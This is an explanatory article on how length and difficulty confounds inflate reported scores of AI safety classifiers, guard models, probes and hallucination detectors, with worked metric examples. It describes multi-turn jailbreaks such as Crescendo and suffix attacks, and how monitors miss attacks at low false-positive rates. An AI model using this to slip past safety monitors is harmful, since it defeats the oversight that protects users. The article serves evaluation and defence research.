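# Length and difficulty confounds in the evaluation of AI safety classifiers, and the remedies for them

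## What a safety classifier test measures, and how length can stand in for skill

A safety classifier scores a text, a conversation or a sequence of actions for harm or misbehaviour. Developers use these classifiers to screen what users ask large language models, what the models answer and what the models do when they operate tools on their own. Some are guard models, which are language models trained only for screening. Others are probes, which are small classifiers, often just logistic regressions, that take the monitored model's internal activations as input. Developers can also prompt a general-purpose language model to rate how suspicious another model's output or reasoning is, and a model used this way is usually called a monitor. Detectors of hallucinated answers and of lies are also safety classifiers in this sense, and much of the clearest evidence on length and difficulty confounds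 comes from them.

To test a safety classifier, researchers gather examples, label each one harmful (positive) or harmless (negative), run the classifier over them and compare its scores with the labels. The labels come from human annotators, from a second language model used as a judge, or from the way the researchers built the collection. A good result is supposed to mean that the classifier recognises harm. But if the harmful examples are mostly long and the harmless ones mostly short, a classifier that responds only to length will also get a good result.

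### What the usual measures report

Most classifiers output a number, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system raises a flag. The true-positive rate (TPR, also known as recall) is the share of harmful examples that the classifier flags at that threshold, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless examples that it flags. Neither rate means much without the other. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a related kind of test, which measures how often a chat model refuses disguised requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of harmful requests written in look-alike characters, but it also refused 99% of harmless requests written the same way.

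F1 compresses performance at one threshold into a single figure. It is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged examples that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Developers of guard models often compare products by F1. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, reports average F1 scores of 90.9 and 92.1 (out of 100) for two sizes of its guard model over seven benchmarks, against 87.0 for the strongest rival. But F1 depends on how many of the test's examples are harmful. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) examines a set of 731 steps taken by AI agents, 525 of them unsafe. A rule that calls every step unsafe cannot distinguish safe steps from unsafe ones, yet on this set it has perfect recall and a precision of 525/731, or 0.718, which gives it an F1 of 0.836.

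AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold or on the mix of harmful and harmless examples. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. AUROC suits researchers who want to know whether a model's activations carry any information about lying, rather than to deploy a detector, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it as the primary metric for that reason. Thinking of AUROC as a comparison of pairs also makes it easier to see how length can affect the result.

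### A classifier that sees only length

A confound is a property related to both the label and the score that creates or enlarges the association between them. Length is a confound when the harmful examples in a test set are longer than the harmless ones and the classifier's score rises with length, or when the harmful examples are shorter and the score falls with length. Task difficulty, the second confound in this field, is often a shared driver, which is a single cause that moves two measurements together although neither affects the other. For example, a hard problem can make a model write more and also make it more likely to fail, without the extra writing causing the failure.

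Researchers measure length in characters, tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), conversation turns, or actions in an agent's run. A run can be long by one measure and short by another, as when an agent takes many actions but types very short commands in each. Controlling for one measure of length can therefore leave another that still predicts the label.

Suppose a test set holds 100 long texts, 80 of them harmful, and 100 short texts, 20 of them harmful. The classifier scores texts by length alone, giving every long text 1 and every short text 0. The 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts form 10,000 pairs of one harmful text and one harmless text. AUROC is the classifier's total credit over those pairs, divided by 10,000.

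| Harmful text | Harmless text | Pairs | Outcome | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | short | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | harmful text scores higher | 6,400 |
| long | long | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | tie | 800 |
| short | short | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | tie | 800 |
| short | long | 20 × 20 = 400 | harmless text scores higher | 0 |
| | | 10,000 | | 8,000 |

The overall AUROC is 0.80, but every pair within the long half or within the short half is tied, so the AUROC in each half is exactly 0.5. If lengths vary a little within each half, with no relation to harm, these values stay the same on average, because each formerly tied pair is equally likely to be ranked correctly or incorrectly.

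The same calculation works for shares other than 80%. If a share *p* of the long texts and a share 1 − *p* of the short ones are harmful, the AUROC is *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*. In a collection where 90% of the long texts and 10% of the short ones are harmful, scoring texts by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.90.

Switching to another metric does not help. A threshold that flags every long text has a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 20%, a precision of 80% and an F1 of 0.80. The overall FPR also does not show that the rule flags all 20 long harmless texts and none of the 80 short ones.

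Real classifiers rarely rely on length alone, and a mixture of skill and length is harder to interpret. A classifier might place every long text above every short text but also have some skill at ranking texts within each half, where its AUROC is *a*. Its pooled AUROC is then 0.64 + 0.32*a*, because length alone correctly ranks 6,400 of the 10,000 pairs and another 3,200 compare texts from the same half. If *a* is a modest 0.7, the pooled AUROC is 0.86. A reader who compares this with a baseline of 0.5 will greatly overestimate the classifier's skill, because the length rule alone scores 0.80. Computing the AUROC separately within bands of length (stratified AUROC) would distinguish skill from the effect of length.

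### Early cases in language inference and toxicity detection

Researchers in natural-language processing encountered this problem well before anyone was building safety classifiers for chatbots. In 2017, Cai and colleagues found that choosing the longer ending beat random guessing on a test where a system must pick the right ending to a story (recounted in Schoch and Ji, 2025, *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*).

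The best-known case is from natural-language inference, where a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the Stanford dataset SNLI, one of each kind for each premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers' habits made length differ by kind. The median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones had 7 or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral, and a similar share of those with 5 or fewer were entailments. The likely reason is that deleting words from the premise is a quick way to write something that follows from it. Among entailed hypotheses, 8.8% used only words already in the premise, compared with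 0.2% of the others.

Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple text classifier without the premise, which the task requires. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. That 67% reflects word choice as well as length, since negations, for example, pointed to contradiction. They labelled the test examples this classifier got right "easy" and the ones it got wrong "hard". The strongest inference model they tested scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They noted that no individual example was wrong and that the problem was the distribution of the sample.

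Toxicity classifiers, which score online comments for abuse, are much closer to today's safety classifiers. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, worked with 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They mainly wanted to stop their classifier from giving high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", which it did because "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. They also found that toxic comments tended to be shorter and that their neural networks were sensitive to length. So when they added 4,620 harmless passages containing the affected identity terms, they balanced toxic and non-toxic examples within each range of lengths, which they described as especially important. Adding the passages this way brought the false-positive rates for the different terms closer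 together and left the AUROC on ordinary comments almost unchanged (0.960 before, 0.959 after). Dixon and colleagues did not test a version without length balancing, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from it.

The same paper shows that pooling groups can also hide a classifier's skill. In a simulated example with three groups of comments, a classifier separated toxic from non-toxic comments with an AUROC of 0.93 in every group, but gave one group higher scores for both kinds of comment. Pooling the groups lowered the AUROC to 0.79. In the length example above, pooling made the classifier look skilled when it wasn't, because the group with high scores also contained most of the harm. Pooling hides skill when a group's scores are high for reasons unrelated to harm. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) followed up in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with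 Real Data for Text Classification* with metrics for the several ways score distributions can differ between groups.

Like the networks of 2018, large language models can rely on crude cues such as length. Schoch and Ji put worked examples in the prompts of five open models of 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, drawing one class's examples from the longest texts and the other's from the shortest. The models then did worse on test items whose length did not match the examples of their class. The effect generally appeared from about eight examples onwards, and on one dataset a difference of roughly three tokens in average length was enough. The problem persists in recent work. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) reported an AUROC of 0.991 for predicting which multi-turn attacks on chatbots would succeed, but it fell to between 0.65 and 0.70 when they compared only conversations cut to the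 same six turns.

### What a high AUROC leaves out

Even without any confound, AUROC is a poor headline figure for a classifier that runs on live traffic, because almost all of that traffic is harmless. If 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, a classifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% catches 800 of them and raises 199,800 false alarms. An FPR of 1% still produces 9,990 false alarms. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, accordingly put the tolerable FPR for many deployments below 1%. AUROC gives that range almost no weight because it averages the TPR over every possible FPR. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, pointed out that more than half of the score comes from FPRs above 50%, at which nobody would operate. They were writing about attacks that guess whether a record was in a model's training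 data, and they recommended reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR instead.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that use a model's internal signals to spot jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round safety training. One detector, applied to Llama-3, had an AUROC of 0.918 on a family of attacks that add a specially constructed suffix to the request, but it caught only 0.2% of them when the threshold was set for a 5% FPR.

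A classifier can have a high AUROC and still catch no attacks at a low false-positive rate (FPR). If every attack gets the same score and 92% of harmless prompts score lower, the AUROC is 0.92. But the other 8% of harmless prompts score higher than every attack, so a threshold that flags only 5% of harmless prompts catches no attacks. A threshold that flags just over 8% catches all of them. Tehabsim and colleagues observed almost exactly this on Llama-2, where detection of the same attack family rose from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

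Less extreme cases are common. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes an activation-based monitor for AI agents with an AUROC of 0.957 on one test set and a TPR of 64% at a 5% FPR budget. Chegini and colleagues trained a safety classifier that reasons in writing before its verdict. At its default threshold, it caught 76.9% of unsafe texts with an FPR of 15.3%, but when they held the FPR to 1%, it caught 13.8%. A threshold set on one dataset may also produce a different FPR on another. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold for a 5% FPR on curated instructions, but on prompts from real users the FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model.

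Reporting the TPR at a low FPR is therefore good practice, and *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) does so at 1%, 5% and 10% alongside AUROC. But this does not reliably stop a classifier from scoring well by using length. In the 200-text example, it helps if lengths vary at random within the long half. Flagging the longest texts then catches about four harmful texts for each harmless one, so at a 1% FPR the length rule catches only 4% of the harmful texts. If, however, many harmful texts are longer than any harmless text, the rule catches all of those with no false alarms, and length raises the TPR at a low FPR just as it raises AUROC.

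## Test sets in which the two classes differ in length

When harmful and harmless examples differ in length, the difference is usually a side effect of how researchers gathered the data. An automated attack may stop as soon as it works, the two classes may follow different templates, or the harmful and harmless texts may come from different collections.

### Attacks that stop when they succeed

In a multi-turn jailbreak, an attacker spreads a forbidden request over several messages. Researchers usually automate this with three language models. One writes the attacker's messages, the second (the target) answers them, and the third judges after each turn whether the target has complied. The conversation ends when the judge declares success or the attacker reaches a fixed limit on turns. Failed attacks are therefore long and successful ones mostly short, whatever the messages contain.

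The two classes differ in length in Ozmen and Majumdar's test set of Crescendo attacks. A Crescendo attack opens with harmless background questions and moves a step closer to the forbidden request at each turn. The positive class is successful attacks and the negative class is failed ones, with no ordinary conversations in the set. Ozmen and Majumdar launched 7,525 attacks on four open-weight models, with a limit of eight turns, and 69.6% succeeded. The successful attacks lasted 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack lasted eight.

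They wanted to predict success from the shape of a conversation. They turned each message into a vector (a list of numbers representing its content), so that a conversation became a path through a space. They calculated features of the path, such as its total length, the distance between its first and last points, and the longest stretch in which it kept moving in one direction. They trained two simple classifiers, logistic regression and an ensemble of decision trees, on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest.

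The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991 whether or not the number of turns was among the features. Without it, path length became the most important feature, because it sums the distances between consecutive messages and so grows with every turn. Deleting the length variable from a classifier's inputs therefore does not stop it from using length, and a guard model that reads raw text has no separate length variable to delete.

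The 0.991 would be no use to a live monitor either, because at the third turn of a conversation nobody knows whether it will end at the fourth turn or the eighth. The experimenters also chose the eight-turn limit, and a different limit would have changed how far apart the two classes were.

Ozmen and Majumdar equalised length by keeping only the conversations with at least six turns and cutting each to its first six. This left 2,926 conversations, of which 21.9% were successes. AUROC fell to between 0.653 and 0.700, depending on the classifier and how they turned messages into vectors. Recall was 66% to 69%, but precision was only 29% to 32%.

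Some of the remaining signal may not be an early warning, because an attack that succeeded on its sixth turn keeps its successful ending after the cut, while every failed attack loses its last two turns. Ozmen and Majumdar partly addressed this in their next experiment by removing more turns from the end. The AUROC of their logistic regression fell from 0.697 with six turns to 0.648 with four and 0.609 with two. The AUROC of Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, fell from 0.575 with six turns to 0.494 with four, which is chance. The path features therefore carry some information before the ending.

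That information might not be about the attacker's tactics, though. Attack success rates across the four target models ranged from 48% for gpt-oss-120b to 81% for Qwen 2.5. If similar differences persist among the longer conversations, a classifier could beat chance by identifying which model was answering.

### How much of the signal was length?

Ozmen and Majumdar attribute 95.1% of the "squared discriminability" in the first experiment to length. The figure comes from a simple statistical model, which starts with a single feature. Suppose the feature has a normal distribution in each class, with different means but the same standard deviation σ. Its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the gap between the two means divided by σ. Now draw one positive and one negative example at random. The difference between their values is also normal. Its mean is the gap between the classes, and its standard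 deviation is √2 × σ, because the variances add. AUROC is the probability that the difference has the right sign:

AUROC = Φ(SNR / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Next, add a second feature that is independent of the first within each class. Divide each feature by its standard deviation, so that the gaps between the class means are SNR_length and SNR_shape. The best score is a weighted sum in which each feature's weight is its own SNR. The gap between the class means of this sum is SNR_length² + SNR_shape², and its variance within each class is the same quantity. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives √(SNR_length² + SNR_shape²). Putting this into the one-feature formula gives Ozmen and Majumdar's result:

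AUROC = Φ(√((SNR_length² + SNR_shape²) / 2))

An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to a total squared SNR of 2 × 2.366², or 11.19. When every conversation has six turns, SNR_length is zero, and the highest AUROC, 0.700, gives a squared SNR for shape of 2 × 0.524², or 0.55. That leaves 10.64 for length, which is 95.1% of the total. With the lowest AUROC, 0.653, length's share would be 97.2%.

The percentage is calculated correctly but is easy to misread, because it refers to a squared quantity, not AUROC. Under this model, length alone would give an AUROC of 0.989. Adding shape to length would raise AUROC by 0.002, while adding length to shape would raise it by 0.291.

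The model's assumptions are harder to defend. It requires length to be normally distributed with the same variance in both classes, but every failed attack had exactly eight turns, so the number of turns does not vary among failures. If every success came before the eighth turn, as Ozmen and Majumdar state, counting turns would separate the classes perfectly and the formula would give length an infinite SNR. The observed 0.991 suggests that a few successes needed all eight turns. Path length does vary among failures, but there is no reason to expect its variance to be the same in both classes.

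The model also assumes that length and shape are independent among successes and among failures. This is doubtful, since a compliant target could produce both a quicker success and a more direct path. Suppose that length and shape have a correlation ρ within each class, and that higher values of both point towards success. The total is then

SNR_total² = (SNR_length² + SNR_shape² − 2ρ × SNR_length × SNR_shape) / (1 − ρ²)

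If the total stays at 11.19 and shape at 0.55, the squared SNR of length alone is 10.2 (91% of the total) when ρ is 0.5, and 6.0 (54%) when ρ is −0.5. The contributions of length and shape no longer add up to the total, so length has no single correct share. Even when ρ is −0.5, length alone would reach an AUROC of about 0.96.

The two AUROCs also come from different populations. The full set has about 5,240 successes and 2,290 failures. The six-turn set has nearly all of the failures but only about 640 of the successes, because the other 88% ended before the sixth turn. The resulting drop in the success rate from 69.6% to 21.9% does not itself affect AUROC. But the remaining successes all took at least six turns, and they probably look more like failures than two-turn successes do. If so, part of the fall from 0.991 to 0.700 comes from a harder set of examples, and the 95.1% overstates the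 role of length. Scoring the same 2,926 conversations before and after cutting them to six turns would separate the two effects.

Even so, length clearly dominated the first experiment, given how the attacks ended and which feature replaced the turn count. The 95.1% is best read as an example of a model fitting these data poorly.

### Classes built to different designs

A stopping rule usually leaves some overlap in length between the classes, since a few successful attacks take as long as the failures. If the two classes follow different templates, their lengths may not overlap. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, found this in 1,800 conversations they took from CoSafe, a public dataset. The 750 positives are attacks that escalate over three user turns. The 1,050 negatives all have one turn, and many of them are direct attacks, so "negative"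 here does not mean harmless.

Mishra and colleagues tested a score meant to detect harm that builds up over a conversation. The score is a weighted average of three signals: how far the conversation has drifted in meaning from its opening, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed about people or organisations, and whether its refusals are becoming less frequent. On CoSafe, the score had an AUROC of 0.9999, while the number of turns alone had an AUROC of 1.0.

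The drift signal explains most of the agreement between the two. A conversation with one turn cannot drift from its own opening, so the negatives' scores were almost all zero and none exceeded 0.018. Without the drift signal, AUROC fell to 0.792. GPT-4o-mini, judging the full transcripts, scored only 0.659, probably because the direct attacks in the negative class look harmful too. A developer choosing a monitor by its CoSafe result would therefore have picked a turn counter over a judge that reads the whole conversation.

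No statistical adjustment can correct for length in this test set, because every three-turn conversation is positive and every one-turn conversation is negative, so the AUROC within either length is undefined. Mishra and colleagues therefore had to replace the negatives, first with 132 three-turn conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users had shared. They also built their own benchmark, CRA-Bench, with 600 attacks and 600 harmless "twins" on similar topics, all eight turns long.

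| Score | AUROC on CoSafe (3 turns against 1) | AUROC on CoSafe attacks and ShareGPT chats (3 against 3) | AUROC on CRA-Bench (8 against 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Weighted average of three signals | 0.9999 | 0.083 | 0.598 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.659 | – | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.083 means that an ordinary chat scored higher than an attack in about 92% of pairs. Mishra and colleagues explain that drift rises with any change of subject, which is common in ordinary conversation. The threshold they had set on CoSafe flagged all 120 ordinary chats in an early sample.

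The fall from 0.9999 to 0.083 reflects more than length, however, because replacing the negatives also swapped direct attacks for harmless chats and changed the source of the chats. The change of source could also inflate the score of a classifier that learns from examples, because it may recognise the source. Mishra and colleagues trained a small neural network on CoSafe, which had an AUROC of 0.992 on the three-turn set even with a training penalty that discouraged it from encoding length. When they trained the network on synthetic conversations instead and tested it on the same attacks and 222 ShareGPT chats, it reached 0.919. The second figure is better evidence of skill, because the network could not have learned CoSafe's style in training.

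In CRA-Bench, conversations in both classes have eight turns, so turn count can't distinguish them, but the template still left other differences unrelated to harm. In one of the three attack families, the user gradually collects information about a person. The attacks concern fictional people, while their harmless twins concern historical figures such as Marie Curie. The software that picks out names found more of them in the harmless conversations, which therefore tended to get higher scores. The weighted average had an AUROC of 0.159 in that family, compared with 0.985 and 1.000 in the other two.

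### Harmful and harmless texts from different sources

Many tests of prompt classifiers take harmful prompts from a safety benchmark and harmless ones from a general collection of instructions or questions. The classifier can then succeed by learning what each collection looks like. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) paired benchmarks such as AdvBench and HarmBench with general datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, and tested probes on models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate when the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. But probes trained on other harmful collections caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench.

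Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these rewritten prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned patterns of phrasing and trigger words. Length may also have contributed, but they did not report the lengths of the two classes, and rephrasing a prompt can change its length. Their experiments are strong evidence that probes learn to recognize a prompt's source, but only weak evidence about the effect of length.

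Differences in length between sources can be large, and their direction depends on which datasets a researcher pairs. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) reports average lengths for several datasets. These were used to fine-tune models, not to test guard models, but their origins are similar. Responses averaged 56 tokens in the general harmless set, 123 in one harmful set and 374 in another, so the two harmful sets differed more from each other than the first did from the harmless set. Prompts averaged 15 and 17 tokens in the harmful sets, compared with 13 in the general harmless set and 41 in a set of legal prompts. A length rule learned with one harmless source could therefore fail with another, or even favor the wrong class.

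Matching the classes by topic does not guarantee that their lengths match. JailbreakBench, a common test set for jailbreaks and defences, has harmless requests on the same topics as its harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues chose it for that reason, arguing that a model that separates the two classes must be responding to harm rather than topic.

Taking both classes from the same source is not enough either. Mishra and colleagues searched 200,000 English conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots, and found 59 that escalated towards harm according to moderation labels. They compared these with 59 harmless conversations from the same collection. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.68, while their weighted average of three signals had 0.59. With so few conversations, the uncertainty on the 0.68 is about 0.1 either way, and Mishra and colleagues do not treat the comparison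 as reliable.

Length can also reveal the label in tests that use a model's responses. A refusal can take one sentence, while an answer to a harmful request may run to several paragraphs. For *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) collected responses from Phi-4-mini, a small language model, to harmful requests from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. The positive class was responses that complied, so a rule that measures only length could score well if those responses were longer than the refusals.

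Guo and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, sycophancy, hallucination and prompt injection. Their baselines included response length and a classifier trained on word frequencies. A single general question to Jev beat both on 25 of 31 benchmarks. On the other six, at least one of the two did as well as Jev or better.

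## Labels whose errors depend on length

Length can also confound a test through its labels. Suppose harmful and harmless texts have the same distribution of lengths, but the grader marks some long harmless texts as harmful. The labels then correlate with length, so a classifier that responds only to length agrees with them more often than chance.

A hallucination classifier, for example, must flag answers that are fluent but false. Researchers ask a language model thousands of factual questions. People rarely check every answer, so an automatic grader usually labels each one correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer.

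### How word overlap penalises long answers

Many studies have graded answers with ROUGE-L, a measure designed to evaluate summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. Researchers usually combine the two into an F1 score and call an answer correct if the score reaches a threshold such as 0.3.

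If an answer of *n* words contains the full reference of *r* words, recall is 1, precision is *r*/*n* and F1 is 2*r*/(*n* + *r*). F1 falls below 0.3 once the answer is more than about 5.7 times as long as the reference, so a correct six-word answer fails if the reference is one word. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives the example of a question asking when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with the reference "1813". The model answered with a twelve-word sentence naming the author and the year. Its F1 is 0.15, so the grader labels it a hallucination.

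Short wrong answers can pass. For another question in the same paper, the reference is "24 episodes" and the model answered "23 episodes". One of the two words matches, so F1 is 0.5. Labels that fail long correct answers or pass short wrong ones make length look like a good hallucination detector.

### Independent and correlated label errors

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) worked out how label errors affect the AUROC of detectors that give each answer an uncertainty score. The true AUROC, *A*, compares the scores of correct answers, which should be lower, with those of incorrect answers. But a test can only compare answers *labelled* correct with answers *labelled* incorrect, and either label may be wrong.

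Let *a* be the share of "correct" labels that are right and *b* the share of "incorrect" labels that are right. Assume first that label errors are independent of the detector's score both among the truly correct answers and among the truly incorrect ones. If *A* is 0.8, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.8, the measured AUROC is the total of the last column below.

| Truth about the answer labelled correct | Truth about the answer labelled incorrect | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores lower | Contribution |
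|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | incorrect | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.576 |
| correct | correct | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.090 |
| incorrect | incorrect | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.040 |
| incorrect | correct | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| | | 1.00 | | 0.710 |

The sum simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*a* + *b* − 1) × (*A* − 0.5)

The factor *a* + *b* − 1 comes from the grader and is the same for every detector, so independent errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion. The ranking of detectors stays the same, apart from sampling noise, as long as *a* + *b* is more than 1. Santilli and colleagues call this estimate "unbiased" in their main text but correctly describe it as biased towards 0.5 in their appendix.

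They also call *a* and *b* the grader's true-positive and true-negative rates, but both are predictive values (*a* is the grader's precision). Confusing precision with the true-positive rate can cause large errors. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 80% of incorrect ones. If half of the answers are correct, *a* is 0.82, *b* is 0.89, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.8 has a measured AUROC of 0.71. If only a tenth are correct, *a* falls to 0.33, *b* rises to 0.99, and the same detector's measured AUROC is 0.60. So even independent grading errors can make a detector look worse on one dataset than on another.

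The formula no longer holds when the errors correlate with the score. If the grader tends to accept wrong answers that the detector scores as confident, and to reject right answers that it scores as uncertain, the chances in the fourth column of the table all go up. The measured AUROC is then higher than it would be with independent errors. Santilli and colleagues conclude that it also exceeds the true AUROC, but their argument doesn't establish this. In the example, the measured AUROC would be above 0.71, but it would exceed the true 0.8 only if the chances rose by more than 0.09 on average. Their main conclusion still stands, because the size of the effect now depends on the detector and can change the ranking.

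In a small example, a grader labels 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. Half of each group is long and half is short, so length carries no information about correctness. The grader wrongly fails 40% of the long correct answers and wrongly passes 40% of the short incorrect ones.

| Answers | Number | Labelled correct | Labelled incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Long, correct | 50 | 30 | 20 |
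| Short, incorrect | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Long, incorrect | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 200 | 100 (70 short, 30 long) | 100 (30 short, 70 long) |

The grader labels 80% of the answers correctly. A rule that flags long answers has a true AUROC of 0.5 but scores 0.70 against these labels. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.8 and no sensitivity to length scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.68, so the test ranks this good detector below the useless length rule.

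### The same answers under different graders

Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect in practice by testing eight uncertainty methods on four question-answering datasets, using answers from four models of about 7 billion parameters. They labelled the same answers with seven graders. Some counted shared words, as ROUGE does, and others compared embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. The rest were language models, including Qwen2.5-72B, which was prompted to judge whether an answer matched the reference.

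Some of the uncertainty scores depend on length by construction. Negative sequence probability, for instance, multiplies the probabilities the model gave each token of its answer and reverses the sign. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 50-token answer has a probability of 0.005. The longer answer is scored as much more uncertain, although the model was equally sure of every token. Other methods also correlated with length, some positively and some negatively.

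The ranking of the methods changed with the grader. Two baselines that used only token or character counts competed with the real methods under word-overlap and embedding-based graders, but came last when a language model did the grading. The relative rankings of negative sequence probability, perplexity (which averages over tokens instead of multiplying) and probes also changed a great deal. Santilli and colleagues trained one probe on labels from the LLM judge and another on labels from a version of ROUGE. A probe trained on a grader's labels can learn the grader's mistakes, and repeating those mistakes then raises its score when the same grader is used in the test.

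Four people rated each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to help establish which graders to trust. The language-model graders agreed with the raters best. Among answers on which all four raters agreed, ROUGE-L F1 favoured short ones, while the language-model graders showed no visible dependence on length. But these were the clearest cases, and the prompt had asked for a single brief sentence. The comparison is therefore good evidence against ROUGE, but weaker evidence that language-model graders grade long or doubtful answers fairly.

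*The Illusion of Progress* shows how large the effect can be for a single detector. The paper labels answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three datasets twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. For Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 under ROUGE and 0.584 under the judge, so it lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over chance. The paper reports a drop of 45.9%, but that divides the difference by the lower figure. Relative to 0.852, the drop is 31%.

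If the judge is closer to the truth, independent errors in ROUGE cannot explain this result, because they would have pulled the ROUGE figure towards 0.5, and it was the higher of the two. Only 7.8% of Mistral's answers were marked correct under ROUGE, compared with 39.0% under the judge. Answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.934 under ROUGE, higher than all six detectors in the comparison, and 0.634 under the judge.

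The experimenters devised one of those six detectors themselves. It measures how many independent directions a model's internal activations use (their effective rank). On the same answers, it scored 0.925 under ROUGE and 0.678 under the judge. Its correlation with length was 0.80 on Mistral, and the paper presents it as an example of ROUGE misleading researchers as they develop a method.

Another experiment lengthened Mistral's answers without changing their content, by repeating their sentences. The AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. The paper does not name the detector, but 0.852 is also the value it reports for perplexity.

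Three people assessed 200 of Mistral's answers, and their verdicts agreed with those of the GPT-4o-mini judge far more than with ROUGE (0.723 against 0.142). But the experimenters chose these answers because the two graders disagreed on them, so the figures show which grader is more often right when the two disagree, not how often either is wrong overall.

The direction of some length correlations in the paper is puzzling. Perplexity rose with length for Llama (a correlation of 0.84) but fell with length for Mistral (−0.42). A grader that marks long answers wrong should lower the AUROC of a score that falls with length, yet Mistral's perplexity did very well under ROUGE. None of the 216 AUROCs in the paper's full comparison is below 0.5, so the experimenters may have reversed any score that would otherwise have fallen below it, though the paper does not mention this. If they did, they used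 the test labels to choose each score's direction, which nobody can do for a detector in use.

### Does length still predict errors under an LLM judge?

The two studies seem to disagree about how well length itself performs. Under an LLM judge, length ranked last in Santilli and colleagues' study, but *The Illusion of Progress* calls it competitive with complex detectors, though that paper's full results are more mixed. The table gives the AUROC of raw answer length, averaged over the three datasets, and its rank among seven scores (length and the six detectors).

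| Model and prompt | Length under ROUGE | Length under the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no examples | 0.908 (1st) | 0.644 (3rd) |
| Mistral, five examples | 0.865 (1st) | 0.693 (4th) |
| Llama, no examples | 0.790 (1st) | 0.643 (4th) |
| Llama, five examples | 0.692 (6th) | 0.671 (6th) |

The most informative case is Llama given five examples with very short answers. ROUGE and the judge then accepted similar shares of its answers on NQ-Open (28.1% and 29.2%). Once the answers resembled the references in form, length added almost nothing to their ROUGE scores.

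Length's rank also depends on the methods it is compared with. One of the six detectors, LogDet, averaged only 0.52 to 0.65 under the judge, so length was unlikely to come last. Santilli and colleagues compared length with a different set of methods, including probes trained on labelled answers. They also asked for answers of one complete sentence, which probably reduced the variation in length that a baseline could use.

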